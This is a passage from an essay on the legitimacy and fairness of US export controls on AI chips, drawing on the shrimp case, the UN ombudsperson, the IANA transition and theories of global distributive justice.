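BIS does worst on participation. Congress exempted BIS's export rules from the usual requirements that US agencies give notice of a proposed rule, let the public take part, and wait before putting the rule into effect. BIS often invites comments after a rule has taken effect, as it has with the remote-access rule, but it doesn't have to consider them before its next decision. When BIS suspended its new ownership test for the Entity List in November 2025, it said in the Federal Register that it had not considered the comments on that test and would keep them for later rulemaking. Companies that had objected to the test got a year's relief because Trump and Xi had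 made a deal.

BIS explains its decisions considerably better than the officials who administered the US shrimp import ban in 1996. It publishes an explanation with each rule. If it intends to refuse a licence, its regulations require it to tell the applicant why, as far as national security allows, and to give the applicant 20 days to respond. But BIS gives a foreign government no such notice before putting its country on a list. The explanations can also be hard to use. WilmerHale notes that the remote-access rule requires data centres already providing "significant" computing power to Chinese and other listed companies to obtain a licence, but does not define "significant" or identify the prohibition that the licence would lift.

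Review of these decisions is weak. An unsuccessful applicant for a licence can appeal to the under secretary of commerce, who runs BIS. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which firms to add to the Entity List and which to remove. It adds a firm by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can block a removal that the others support. A firm has no right to a hearing before the committee adds it. It can submit a request for removal afterwards, which BIS estimates takes 15 hours to prepare, but the same committee decides.

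American courts offer little more protection. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. Because of BIS's exemption, the company could not use the ordinary grounds for challenging an agency's reasoning and had to show that BIS had clearly exceeded its statutory powers. The electronics company Xiaomi had been much more successful in 2021 against the Department of Defense, which had designated it a Chinese military company. The department had no comparable exemption. A judge found its evidence weak and suspended the designation, and the department soon dropped it. So courts can review at least some security decisions about foreign companies without causing obvious harm.

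A challenge to the remote-access rule would probably have to argue, as Changji Esquel did, that the agency exceeded its statutory authority. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended its powers to cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. BIS can answer that it is regulating what happens to the chips, not the renting itself, and that asking for clearer powers does not mean it lacks them. Even if a court struck the rule down, Malaysians would benefit only because Congress had not authorised BIS to make it.

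The rule's substance has some of the same faults as the shrimp ban. American officials rejected shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets because it came from the wrong country. BIS's exemption for American-owned data centres in Malaysia likewise excludes locally owned ones with identical safeguards. Even if American parent companies are easier to punish, BIS could let foreign owners show that they offer an equally good guarantee, for instance by posting a bond or accepting the jurisdiction of American courts. BIS also gives existing operators only 90 days, which is even shorter than the four months that the WTO judges criticised.

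### Kadi and the UN ombudsperson

Security officials often argue that their work is too urgent or secret for outside review. The UN Security Council acted as if this were true of its list of people linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, whose assets every state had to freeze. Kingsbury and colleagues describe how three Swedish citizens of Somali descent challenged their listing before a European Union court. The Council's sanctions committee soon removed two of them from the list. It also began to accept requests for removal, but only from governments, and listed people still had no procedural rights of their own.

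A lawsuit by Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, forced a larger change. The committee put him on its sanctions list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's freeze because the authorities had neither told him the evidence against him nor given him a chance to answer it. The court reviewed only the European law that carried out the Security Council's decision and claimed no power over the Council itself, but the Council needed such laws for its sanctions to work.

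In December 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson, an independent official who hears directly from listed people, questions governments and reports to the committee. It strengthened the office in 2011. If the ombudsperson recommends removing someone, that person now comes off the list after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep them on it or a member refers the case to the full Council. On BIS's committee, by contrast, a firm stays on the list unless everyone agrees to remove it. Kadi left the UN list in October 2012, after the ombudsperson had reviewed his case. The following year the European court upheld the ruling in his favor because the authorities had produced no evidence for the allegations.

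The reform is limited, because the ombudsperson deals only with the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State and governments can withhold classified information. Still, the Security Council, which has far more legal authority than BIS, accepted an outside check on its security decisions, and its sanctions continued.

Recipient states might be able to use similar pressure. Malaysia is writing its own laws to support the American controls, so a Malaysian court could demand evidence before letting customs officers seize a shipment based on an American list. But the European Union could defy the Security Council at little risk, whereas recipient states face a BIS threat of import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Several recipient states acting together, or a supplier state such as the Netherlands, would have a better chance than one recipient state alone.

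### The security exception

Malaysia could try to repeat the shrimp case by suing the United States at the WTO over chips. The United States relied on Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in the shrimp case, but it would defend its chip rules under Article XXI. That article lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. It also lets a government withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its security. Unlike Article XX, it does not ban arbitrary and unjustifiable discrimination, so the judges would have no similar basis for demanding hearings and reasons.

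The United States has long maintained that each government decides for itself whether Article XXI applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019 in a case about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods travelling through Russia to Central Asia. It held that judges can check whether an emergency exists, whether the government has identified its security interests in good faith, and whether the measure could plausibly protect them. Russia passed the test because of its conflict with Ukraine. Kumar, on Völkerrechtsblog, points out that the ruling leaves governments substantial discretion and that no panel has yet applied WTO trade rules to AI chip controls.

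The United States might therefore win a dispute over its limits on chip sales to China, where it can point to military tension and the Chinese army's use of chips. Limits on what Malaysian companies may buy would be harder to defend, although the United States could argue that they keep the same chips from reaching China. Its willingness to approve H200 sales to China for a share of the revenue might weaken that argument. It's unclear how far an agreement on trade in goods covers American rules on sales from Taiwan to Malaysia, or on renting out chips already in Malaysia.

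Even if a foreign state won its case, the ruling might have no legal effect. The Appellate Body has not heard an appeal since 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges (Pahis, 2024, *Appeals after the Appellate Body*). The United States accuses the former judges of "judicial activism" that limits its freedom to regulate (Congressional Research Service, *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*). A government that loses before a panel can now appeal "into the void", which leaves the ruling without binding force. The United States did this after panels rejected its security defence of steel tariffs in 2022. Any fair procedure for chips will have to come from Congress, BIS, or an agreement with the recipient states.

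### Objections to relying on procedure

BIS could hold careful hearings about an unjust rule and then impose it anyway, and the hearings might even give the rule a respectability it doesn't deserve. Kingsbury and colleagues admit that describing global power as administration may help those who already hold it to keep it. On Völkerrechtsblog, Kumar adds that countries would still be ranked under fairer criteria, and that technologically advanced states would have the most influence over the criteria.

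This is true of rules with a bad aim. If BIS means to keep a country behind, a hearing on how far behind it should be kept does not make the aim fair. But many complaints about chip rules concern mistakes, needless burdens and favouritism, which fair procedure can expose. US officials in the shrimp case had to stop demanding American nets everywhere once they had to consider other methods. When an agency has to give reasons, its critics can also challenge those reasons.

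Secrecy is a more practical difficulty. BIS may know about a smuggling route from an informant or an intercepted call, and a full explanation could end the investigation. Yet most of the case for restricting a country is much less sensitive. BIS can describe weaknesses in a country's customs checks, or say how many chips have gone missing, without revealing how it found out. When BIS can't share its evidence, an independent reviewer with a security clearance can read the file and tell the country whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The country still has to trust the reviewer to some extent, but that is better than having to trust the agency that made the decision.

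Hearings also favour governments with money and good lawyers. Singapore can send experts to argue about total processing performance (TPP) thresholds, while a poorer country may not notice the deadline. The four shrimp complainants reduced this problem by acting together, and since 2001 the Advisory Centre on WTO Law in Geneva has given developing countries cheap legal help. A similar centre for chip rules would cost very little compared with the value of the trade. Countries whose military cooperation or investment Washington wants would still have an advantage, but they have it already, and it's probably greater in private talks than in a hearing with published reasons.

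### A minimum procedure

The following procedure would meet the main standards for a country that BIS wants to cap or subject to licensing. The time limits are only suggestions.

1. BIS publishes its criteria for restricting a country and for lifting the restriction, in terms that the country can check. One criterion might be the share of imported chips that inspectors can locate.
2. BIS sends the government a draft of the restriction with its reasons and a summary of the evidence. The government and local companies have 60 days to reply.
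3. If waiting would let buyers hide or move chips, BIS may act at once, but the restriction lapses after 120 days unless BIS has held the hearing and confirmed it.
4. BIS answers the main objections in writing and explains why a narrower measure would not be enough.
5. Any company can earn an exemption by showing that its safeguards are as effective as those of companies that already have one, whoever owns it.
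6. A reviewer whom BIS can neither appoint nor dismiss examines the whole file, including the secret parts. If the reviewer recommends lifting the restriction, it ends after 60 days unless the secretary of commerce overrules the recommendation publicly and gives reasons.
7. Except in an emergency, operators with chips already installed have a year to adapt.
8. An independent office gives poorer countries free legal and technical advice.

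The United States would still make the final decision under this procedure, so Washington might conceivably accept it. Governments that want binding review will find the sixth step too weak. But a secretary who had to overrule an independent reviewer in public would lose political goodwill, especially among allies whose help BIS needs. BIS could adopt most of the steps by regulation, but Congress should put them into law because BIS could otherwise drop them as easily as it adopted them.

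Suppose BIS had followed these steps with Malaysia in 2026. The Malaysian government would have received its letter before the rule, and could have requested the list of chip buyers then instead of after the restriction was in force. BIS might have learned that part of the problem was missing customs data, and settled for a register of imports instead of a licence for every Malaysian-owned data centre. If BIS had still insisted on licences, Malaysia would have had written reasons to put before the reviewer and a published standard to meet to get the restriction lifted.

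## The 2016 IANA transition: ending one state's control of internet naming

Even the fairest procedure at BIS would leave the final decision with the US government. A supplier state could also give up its power altogether, as the US Commerce Department, which includes BIS, has done once. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used to approve every change to the internet's master list of domains. NTIA gave up that role on 1 October 2016 by letting its contract with the organisation that keeps the list expire.

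### What IANA does

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) is the name for three record-keeping jobs that ensure the internet's names and numbers are unique. The best-known record is the root zone file, which lists the top-level domains, such as .com and Malaysia's .my, and tells computers where to look up the names under each one. IANA also gives large blocks of numeric addresses to five regional registries, which pass them on to networks. Its third job is to record the protocol numbers that software uses to recognise different kinds of traffic, such as port 25 for email.

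These records are useful only if everyone relies on the same ones. If two root files listed different operators for .my, one web address could lead to two different sites.

From 2000, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, did this work under contracts with NTIA that cost the government nothing. According to NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016), ICANN applied policies that the users of each record had developed, and its board could not change those policies on its own.

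NTIA took part only in changes to the root zone. If Malaysia's registry wanted to move .my to new servers, for example, ICANN would check the request, NTIA would confirm that ICANN had followed its procedures and authorise the change, and the American company Verisign would edit the root zone file (NTIA, 2014). NTIA called its part clerical and said that it used no discretion. It is not known to have refused any change that ICANN had processed.

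The Commerce Department still had some influence beyond these checks. In 2005 it asked ICANN to delay approving .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography, after thousands of people complained. ICANN delayed, rejected the domain in 2007 and approved it only in 2011. Other governments had doubts about .xxx too, so the American request may not have decided the outcome. But only the US government could hold up an entry in the root or award ICANN's contract to somebody else.

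### Pressure to end the American role

In June 1998 the Commerce Department announced that private organisations should take over management of the domain name system by September 2000 at the latest. It then signed a series of IANA contracts. In June 2005 NTIA announced that the United States would "maintain its historic role" in authorising changes to the root, but it later said that everyone had always expected its role to be temporary.

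By then, other governments were objecting openly. *Impact of Internet Governance* (2013) reports that Brazil, China, South Africa and some Arab states disliked ICANN's position as a private company under contract to one government. At UN talks in 2005, the American delegation refused to consider giving up the root zone file. The governments settled for an annual Internet Governance Forum, where they can discuss such questions but not decide them.

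In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how widely the agency monitored internet traffic. The disclosures made it much harder to ask foreigners to trust an American steward, although the agency's spying did not depend on the root zone and ending NTIA's contract would not have stopped it. That October the heads of ten organisations that run the internet's technical systems met in Uruguay. W3C's *Montevideo Statement on the Future of Internet Cooperation* (2013) records their concern about surveillance and their call to speed up "the globalization of ICANN and IANA functions", with all governments on an equal footing. ICANN's president signed it, although ICANN worked under the American contract.

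The US government also acted out of self-interest. NTIA's *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016) acknowledges that the American role had long irritated foreign governments and had led some to propose that the United Nations or its telecommunications agency take over. Officials expected these calls to grow if the United States kept its role. They hoped that giving up this limited power would keep governments they distrusted from gaining greater control.

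### The handover

On 14 March 2014 NTIA asked ICANN to organise the drafting of a plan to replace the American role, and published its conditions at the same time. The plan needed broad support among the people who ran and used the system. It had to strengthen the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments make decisions together. It also had to keep the domain name system secure and stable, meet the needs of IANA's customers, and keep the internet open. NTIA would reject any plan that replaced the agency with a government-led or intergovernmental body.

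A coordination group started work that July. It had 30 members from 13 communities, according to ICG's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal*, and it asked the users of each record to write their own plan. The address registries and the engineers who set protocol numbers proposed few changes, since they already worked directly with ICANN. The domain-name groups had to replace NTIA, so they proposed a new affiliate of ICANN, now called Public Technical Identifiers, to do the IANA work under contract. A committee of customers would monitor the affiliate. If the affiliate kept failing, the community could move its work elsewhere without dismantling ICANN, because the affiliate was a separate company.

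That still left ICANN's board with no outside supervisor. The domain-name groups therefore made their plan conditional on new checks on the board. A second working group designed these checks and gave the power to use them to an "Empowered Community" of five groups, which represent organisations concerned with generic domains such as .com, operators of country domains such as .my, the address registries, ordinary internet users, and governments.

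Together these groups can reject ICANN's budgets and bylaw changes, remove its directors, and send a dispute to binding independent review. To use one of these powers, a group must file a petition and get a second group's support. The community then meets the board to look for a solution. If they find none, the groups have 21 days to decide whether to use the power. Four of the five must agree to reject a budget or remove the whole board, and three must agree to remove one director or reject a bylaw change. Any attempt fails if more than one group objects. As a last resort, the community can ask a California court to enforce its decision. The board cannot abolish these powers alone, because the community must approve changes to the bylaws that protect them.

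Governments kept a mainly advisory role. If no government objects to their committee's advice, the board needs a 60 per cent vote to reject it. But the committee cannot vote when the other groups consider whether to challenge how the board handled that advice, and no government official can be a voting director. Malaysia's government is one of more than a hundred members of the committee, which is one of the five groups.

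ICANN delivered the plan in March 2016, after more than 600 meetings and calls. NTIA found in June that it met the conditions. ICANN and Verisign then finished a 90-day test of a root zone system without NTIA's approval step, which they ran in parallel with the real one. Nobody ran a similar trial of the Empowered Community. NTIA thought a trial was unnecessary because it hoped the community's member groups would never have to use their powers.

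Two days before the contract was to expire, the attorneys general of Texas, Arizona, Oklahoma and Nevada sued to stop the handover. ICANN's summary of the case lists claims under the First Amendment and under the constitutional clause that lets Congress dispose of federal property. Hanks (2016), the federal judge in Texas who heard the case, refused to intervene. He observed that any past harm by ICANN had happened under the oversight the states wanted to keep. Domain Incite's *Judge says IANA transition suit unlikely to succeed* reports that he also found the states had not shown a substantial threat of irreparable injury. The contract expired on schedule, and the states dropped their case within weeks.

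### American law after the contract

While the plan was still in draft, the coordination group promised that the US government would no longer have "any unique or special authority" over this part of the internet (ICG (2015)). That promise is accurate about the contract and the root zone, but it understates the effect of American law. ICANN is still a Californian corporation, so courts and officials there can give it orders that they could not give a foreign body.

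In 2016, victims of terrorism who had won judgments against Iran asked a US appeals court to let them seize Iran's domain, .ir. The court refused, partly to protect other people who relied on the domain name system, but the decision rested with an American court. US sanctions also apply to ICANN's dealings with listed countries, and in 2018 an ICANN working group urged it to seek a general licence from the US Treasury. In 2020 the Internet Society wanted to sell the operator of .org to a private equity firm for over $1 billion. California's attorney general urged ICANN to block the sale, and ICANN did so two weeks later.

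ICANN would have to obey some country's law wherever it moved. Before 2016, though, one office of the American government could in principle have refused an entry in the root by withholding a signature. Now officials would need a court order, a sanctions decision or a new law, all of which take longer and leave more room for objection. By Pettit's standard of non-domination, this is a considerable improvement, though an incomplete one, because only Americans elect the Congress that could pass such a law.

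The transition did less for foreign governments that wanted a share of the power. France, Brazil and Russia were among those that complained in 2016 that the plan would marginalise them. They had lost the main argument two years earlier, when NTIA ruled out any intergovernmental replacement before the talks began. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, they should have been able to contest that decision. NTIA had a reason to rule it out, since several of the governments that wanted UN control censor the internet at home. But Brazil and South Africa are democracies, and NTIA could have let their preferred model compete openly with the others.

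### The arrangement since 2016

The technical work has gone well. According to CADE's *Review finds IANA numbering services met performance targets in 2025*, a review found that IANA met its obligations to the address registries that year, with one shortfall in a lookup service that met its targets 80 per cent of the time. The reviewers invited public comments and received none. IANA (2026) reports strong support in its annual customer survey, though a survey of its own customers is weak evidence.

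ICANN also passed a harder test of its neutrality in March 2022, when it refused the Ukrainian government's request, made days after Russia's full-scale invasion, to withdraw the .ru domain. ICANN explained that its job was to keep the internet working, not to punish anyone. Governments on opposing sides of a war can all rely on a shared list of domains only if the organization that maintains it stays neutral, though many of Ukraine's supporters would have preferred a different answer.

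The community's powers over the board have fared worse. The bylaws require regular outside reviews of ICANN's accountability and transparency. The last one ended in 2020, and in May 2025 the board postponed the next indefinitely. The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which represents ordinary users, petitioned the other four groups in the Empowered Community to challenge the decision. This was the first attempt to use the Empowered Community against the board, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails*. No other group supported it. The country-domain operators objected because they thought ICANN was stuck in constant reviews and should redesign the review system first.

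A year later the board changed the bylaws to allow the delay, and ALAC petitioned against the change. In its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026), ALAC calculates that the next review might not report until September 2029, nine years after the last, and accuses ICANN of putting profitable new domains ahead of its own accountability. The petition needed support from one other group to go further, but none had come forward by the 8 June deadline and it lapsed, according to Wheeler's *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period* (2026).

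The other groups may have disagreed with ALAC, and a check can work by giving the losing side a fair chance to persuade others. ICANN's correspondence log shows that the community did use one power in 2026, when four groups approved changes to the protected bylaws and the governments' committee abstained. Yet the board suspended one of the main safeguards of the 2016 settlement, and the body set up to restrain the board did not get as far as a public meeting on the matter. The groups that could have helped were busy with their own interests in ICANN, and long reviews took up their time.

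Some writers on AI nonetheless treat ICANN as a model. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) presents it as a success for governance by many overlapping decision-making centres, and lists the power to remove directors among its strengths. ICANN's technical record supports this praise, but the events of 2025 and 2026 count against the claim about accountability, because the power to remove directors restrains them only if they believe the community might use it.

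### Why chips are harder to hand over

The operator of .my, its rivals and their governments all lose if the root contains errors, so they comply with IANA without inspectors or fines. Chip controls, by contrast, are meant to deny people something they want. A Chinese company that cannot get a licence gains by finding a smuggler, so any body that took over from BIS would have to investigate, refuse and punish. It couldn't stay out of conflicts as ICANN did over .ru, because its main task would be deciding whom to refuse.

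The US government's role in managing the root zone was also clerical, whereas BIS has wide discretion. ICANN and Verisign could test their system without NTIA because each request had a right answer, and engineers could compare the root zone files produced with and without NTIA's involvement. An application to send H200 chips to a Chinese hospital has no such answer, because officials have to judge how likely the hospital is to pass the chips on and how much that would matter. Unless BIS first turned much of its discretion into published rules, a handover would only give that power to different officials.

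The United States lost very little by giving up the root zone. It kept control of .gov and .mil, ICANN stayed in California, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft supported the plan. NTIA had no statutory duty to manage domain names, so it could end its role by letting a contract expire. BIS licenses chip exports under a statute, which Congress would probably have to amend before a foreign body could make binding licensing decisions. Transferring that authority would also deprive the United States of its means of holding back China's army, and with it a bargaining tool in trade talks. The IANA transition took 18 years and provoked a lawsuit even though the United States gave up little, so nobody should expect a transfer of chip licensing soon.

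The United States might lose less by sharing control over its chips if recipient states could buy good chips elsewhere. The threat of a UN takeover helped persuade Washington in 2014 to agree to give up its oversight of internet naming, and better Chinese chips might have a similar effect. A US government that feared losing Malaysian customers to Huawei could decide that shared control was better than none. But it might equally respond with more pressure, as BIS did when it warned companies against using Huawei's chips. Once good alternatives existed, control over American chips would also be worth less to whoever received it.

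Finally, ICANN had done the IANA work for 16 years before NTIA left, and the engineering community and registries around it had existed even longer. No body now licenses AI chips on behalf of several states, so if BIS withdrew, its rules would lapse with no one to take them over. To create such a body, governments could build on an existing export-control group, which raises separate questions about votes and vetoes, or on the national institutes that test AI models.

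Copying ICANN's mix of companies, engineers and users for chip oversight would be risky, because Nvidia could then help decide whether it may sell its own chips. Companies that profit from domain names already take part in ICANN's decisions, but an error in chip licensing could do more harm. Governments would have to lead chip oversight, an arrangement that NTIA ruled out for the internet.

### What chip-producing states could copy

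The United States could still publish the conditions on which it would share or end its control over chips. Other countries can't find out what would persuade Washington to trust an international body, so they have little reason to help build one. The conditions might include that inspectors can locate nearly all the advanced chips in participating countries, that the body can protect secret evidence, and that it has its own funding. NTIA wrote its conditions alone, but recipient states should help write these.

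Conditions for giving up control also need a deadline. The Commerce Department missed its own deadline of September 2000 by 16 years, and for much of that time it could say that ICANN was not quite ready. A chip-producing state with far more to lose would find it even easier to keep citing new defects. The contract's expiry date eventually helped, because NTIA had to choose between extending the contract and letting it lapse. Most of BIS's rules have no expiry date. Congress could make each country's licensing requirement expire after three years unless BIS showed which published condition remained unmet.

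The domain-name groups were right to insist on checks over ICANN's board before NTIA left. Once an institution has power, its leaders have less reason to accept new limits, and outsiders have less to bargain with. A chip agency would need rules for reviewing its decisions and dismissing its leaders before it received any authority over licences. It should also avoid the weakness that ALAC exposed. If several groups must agree before a decision can be reviewed, a small country with a good complaint may not find the support it needs. A single affected government should be able to start an independent review, and larger majorities should be required only for drastic steps such as dismissing the agency's leaders.

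The 90-day test could be adapted to chip export licensing. For a year, an international panel could judge the same licence applications as BIS, without any power to decide them. Suppose it considered 200 cases and agreed with BIS on 170. A reviewer with access to both files could then determine whether, in the other 30, the panel had missed evidence of smuggling or BIS had refused harmless buyers. The trial would pose little risk to Washington apart from some embarrassment.

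Supplier states could first hand over the chip work that already resembles IANA's: recording who holds which chips, testing whether shipments match their descriptions, and keeping technical definitions up to date. These jobs need accuracy more than political judgement, and most of the parties gain if everyone uses the same records. An independent registry could give Malaysian customs the list of buyers that Malaysia's government has had to request from Washington, while BIS kept its power over licences. The registry's staff would also gain experience that a later licensing body would need. Unlike IANA, the registry would need some inspectors from the beginning, because smugglers would have a reason to lie to it.

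## The world distribution of AI compute: what justice requires

Few advanced AI chips reach most countries, so an international chip registry would have little to record there. Some critics of the chip controls object to that imbalance more than to how BIS makes its rules. Their complaint is about justice, which concerns who ought to have what, rather than legitimacy, which concerns who may decide. Philosophers disagree about how much people in rich countries owe to foreigners. Their answers also depend on whether the compute is for training the most advanced models or for inference (running a finished model to answer requests).

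### Where the compute is

Researchers at Oxford found AI computing hubs, sites where a cloud company rents out AI chips to the public, in only 33 countries, as ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports. Twenty-four had chips suited to training, and the other nine had only chips suited to inference. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, gives a similar total of 32 countries in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) and says that more than 150 have none.

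According to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, the United States hosts 26 of the 132 AI compute hubs, but American companies run 87. At least 61 of the hubs they run must therefore be abroad. China hosts 22 hubs and its companies run 39, while EU countries host 27 and European companies run six.

These counts make China look almost level with the United States because a small hub counts the same as a huge one. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI calculates that the five companies' share had risen from 63 per cent in early 2024.

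Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips or compute rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total, though the true number could be less than half or more than twice that. Including the smuggled chips would bring China's share to roughly 8 per cent.

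Owners don't always use their chips themselves or keep them at home. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and American companies often build abroad, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Even so, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that only three of the 60 or so largest sites, some still under construction, are in China.

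The poorest countries barely appear in any of these figures. The World Bank found that low-income countries had less than 0.1 per cent of the capacity in data centres that rent out space, while high-income countries had 77 per cent. Those data centres handle all kinds of computing, not just AI.

### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

The most widely used classification comes from *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of the same Oxford group. They checked which Nvidia chips six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, offered at each of their 187 sites in October 2023. They put a country in the Compute North if it had the H100 or its predecessor, the A100, which developers use for training. Seventeen countries qualified, including the United States and China. Thirteen more had only the V100, a 2017 chip still good enough for inference,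 and formed the Compute South. The rest had none of these chips and made up the Compute Desert.

The Compute North and Compute South mostly match the division between rich and poor countries that their names suggest. But India was in the Compute North, and Switzerland and Taiwan were in the Compute South, despite Taiwan's chip factories.

The researchers recorded which chips were present but not how many, because the companies keep those numbers secret. Ten experts they interviewed thought the true quantities would favour the United States even more. The researchers also left out private clusters, government supercomputers and Google's own chips, which by Epoch's figures now make up about a fifth of world AI compute. Finland therefore counted as a Compute Desert, although it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with nearly 12,000 AI chips.

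OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes a wider version of the count, which covers nine cloud companies but still records only the types of chip. The number of countries able to train models rose from 17 in the first count to 24 in the later one, which suggests the chips are spreading. However, the first count also included inference chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru, and the later one included none there. Either the companies withdrew old chips or the researchers changed what they counted, so the totals may not be strictly comparable.

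A country in the Compute Desert can still use AI, since a hospital there can rent compute in Dublin, but its government has no jurisdiction over that compute. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that a government with training chips on its territory could insist on auditing a model before anyone trains it. In a later paper, *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu also consider which country's companies own the data centres and which country's companies sell the chips. A data centre in Malaysia owned by Microsoft and supplied by Nvidia would be Malaysian by location but American by ownership and chip supply.

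### What export rules cause and what they don't

The first count was made in October 2023, when no American rule stopped Brazil, Malaysia or Kenya from buying the best AI chips. Yet the cloud companies offered only V100s in Brazil and Malaysia, and none in Kenya. Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that export controls explain why China had no H100s but not why most other countries had older chips or none.

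They think habit and economies of scale explain much of the rest. Cloud companies put their best training chips in the United States because the first big customers were there and developers elsewhere could send their work to America with little loss of speed. Companies spread inference chips more widely because users of a voice assistant, for example, notice the delay when the server is far away.

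Money and electricity also limit access to AI compute. The Carnegie Endowment's figures show American technology companies spending about $670 billion on AI data centres in one year. The IFC, the World Bank's arm for private investment, puts data-centre investment in emerging markets at little more than $25 billion. Skill shortages are both a cause and a result of scarce compute, because developers move to where the chips are. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-day expert workshop whose participants blamed capital costs as well as export controls for excluding smaller economies.

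The export rules matter most to countries that have the money and electricity to build data centres. The United Arab Emirates was in the Compute Desert in 2023. Its 2025 agreement with Washington provided for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, so how much compute it has now depends heavily on American permission. A low-income country with unreliable electricity would get few chips even if BIS abolished every licence requirement, so any complaint it has is against rich countries in general.

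### Who owes fair shares to whom

Cosmopolitans hold that duties of justice extend across borders. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Charles Beitz based one version of this view on John Rawls's theory of justice for a single society. Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off as much as possible. Beitz argued that trade and investment tie countries together so closely that the principle should apply worldwide. A supply chain in which parts cross borders dozens of times is a good example of these ties.

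This doesn't mean that every country should have an equal number of chips. An equal share per person at the end of 2025 would have given Malawi the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s, which would need about 70 megawatts in a country where most people have no electricity at home. Malawians would surely benefit more from the money those chips would cost. For frontier training, Beitz's principle could even favour concentration, if a few companies trained the models and everyone else got cheap access to them. But those companies would have to show that no other arrangement would help the poorest more, and neither they nor the US government decides on that basis.

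The cosmopolitan case is stronger for inference, because a clinic can benefit directly from a small amount of compute. Redistributing some compute also need not slow frontier research much. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that most AI compute doesn't go to frontier AI, and Google and Meta use a lot of theirs to choose advertisements and posts.

Thomas Pogge also extended Rawls's principle to the world, but in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) he starts from the more easily accepted premise that it is wrong to harm people. He argues that rich governments uphold global rules that keep many people in severe poverty when they could feasibly choose better ones. This argument covers only severe harm caused by rules. A country that can't train a frontier model because of BIS has lost income and influence, which is probably not severe enough. Pogge's argument would apply if a rule kept a poor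 country from running a model that detects tuberculosis.

Rawls rejected a worldwide difference principle. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he imagines two equally rich countries, one of which chooses to industrialise while the other prefers a quieter life. Decades later the first is twice as wealthy, and Rawls thinks it owes the second nothing. He recognises a duty to assist "burdened societies", which lack the resources or traditions to run decent institutions, but the duty ends once they can run them. No country needs frontier training compute to do this. The duty might cover inference compute if courts or tax offices could no longer work properly without AI, although Rawls believed that political culture usually matters more than equipment.

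Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that it matters morally whether everyone has enough, not whether some have more than others. On this sufficiency view, people could have a claim to enough inference compute for basic medicine, schooling and public services, but not to a frontier cluster. But how much is enough can change. Adam Smith remarked in 1776 that a day labourer in his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, which the Greeks and Romans had managed without. If banks and employers come to expect everyone to use AI, people will need more compute to take part in ordinary life.

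Thomas Nagel and Michael Blake limit strict equality to people under the same state, but they also accept that everyone has a claim against extreme deprivation. All of the philosophers could therefore support some help with inference for a country whose people lack basic services that AI would make possible, while only the cosmopolitans offer much support for a claim on compute for frontier training. The duty to help would fall on Germany and Saudi Arabia as much as on the states that make chips.

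### Whether end-use rules create a duty of equality

Nagel and Blake both connect equality with coercion, and BIS coerces foreigners to some extent. Their arguments might therefore give a Malaysian data-centre operator a claim to equality that a mere customer would lack.

Nagel argues in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that a state must justify inequalities among its citizens because it forces them to obey its laws and acts in their name, as supposed joint authors. He thinks immigration controls create no such duty, since a state enforces them against foreigners without asking them to accept or uphold the controls. A plain refusal to sell chips resembles an immigration control, but an end-use rule requires more of foreigners, since BIS expects the Malaysian operator to question its customers, report on them, and apply for a licence if its business changes.

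Nagel discusses a closer case, colonial rule. He says that a colonial power acts in its subjects' name in a sense, because it expects them to uphold its laws and claims that the laws serve their interests. BIS also expects those it regulates to uphold its rules, but it says the rules serve American security and foreign policy rather than their interests. On Nagel's terms, the end-use rule therefore probably doesn't trigger a duty of equality. Malaysia's own laws supporting the American controls do fall under his theory, but they create duties for Malaysia's government towards Malaysians.

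It seems odd that BIS should owe foreigners less because it openly puts Americans first. A. J. Julius makes this kind of objection in *Nagel's Atlas* (2006), arguing that under Nagel's theory a tyrant who doesn't even pretend to rule for his subjects' benefit would escape the demands of justice. The objection is convincing, but it is a reason to revise Nagel's theory and does not follow from it.

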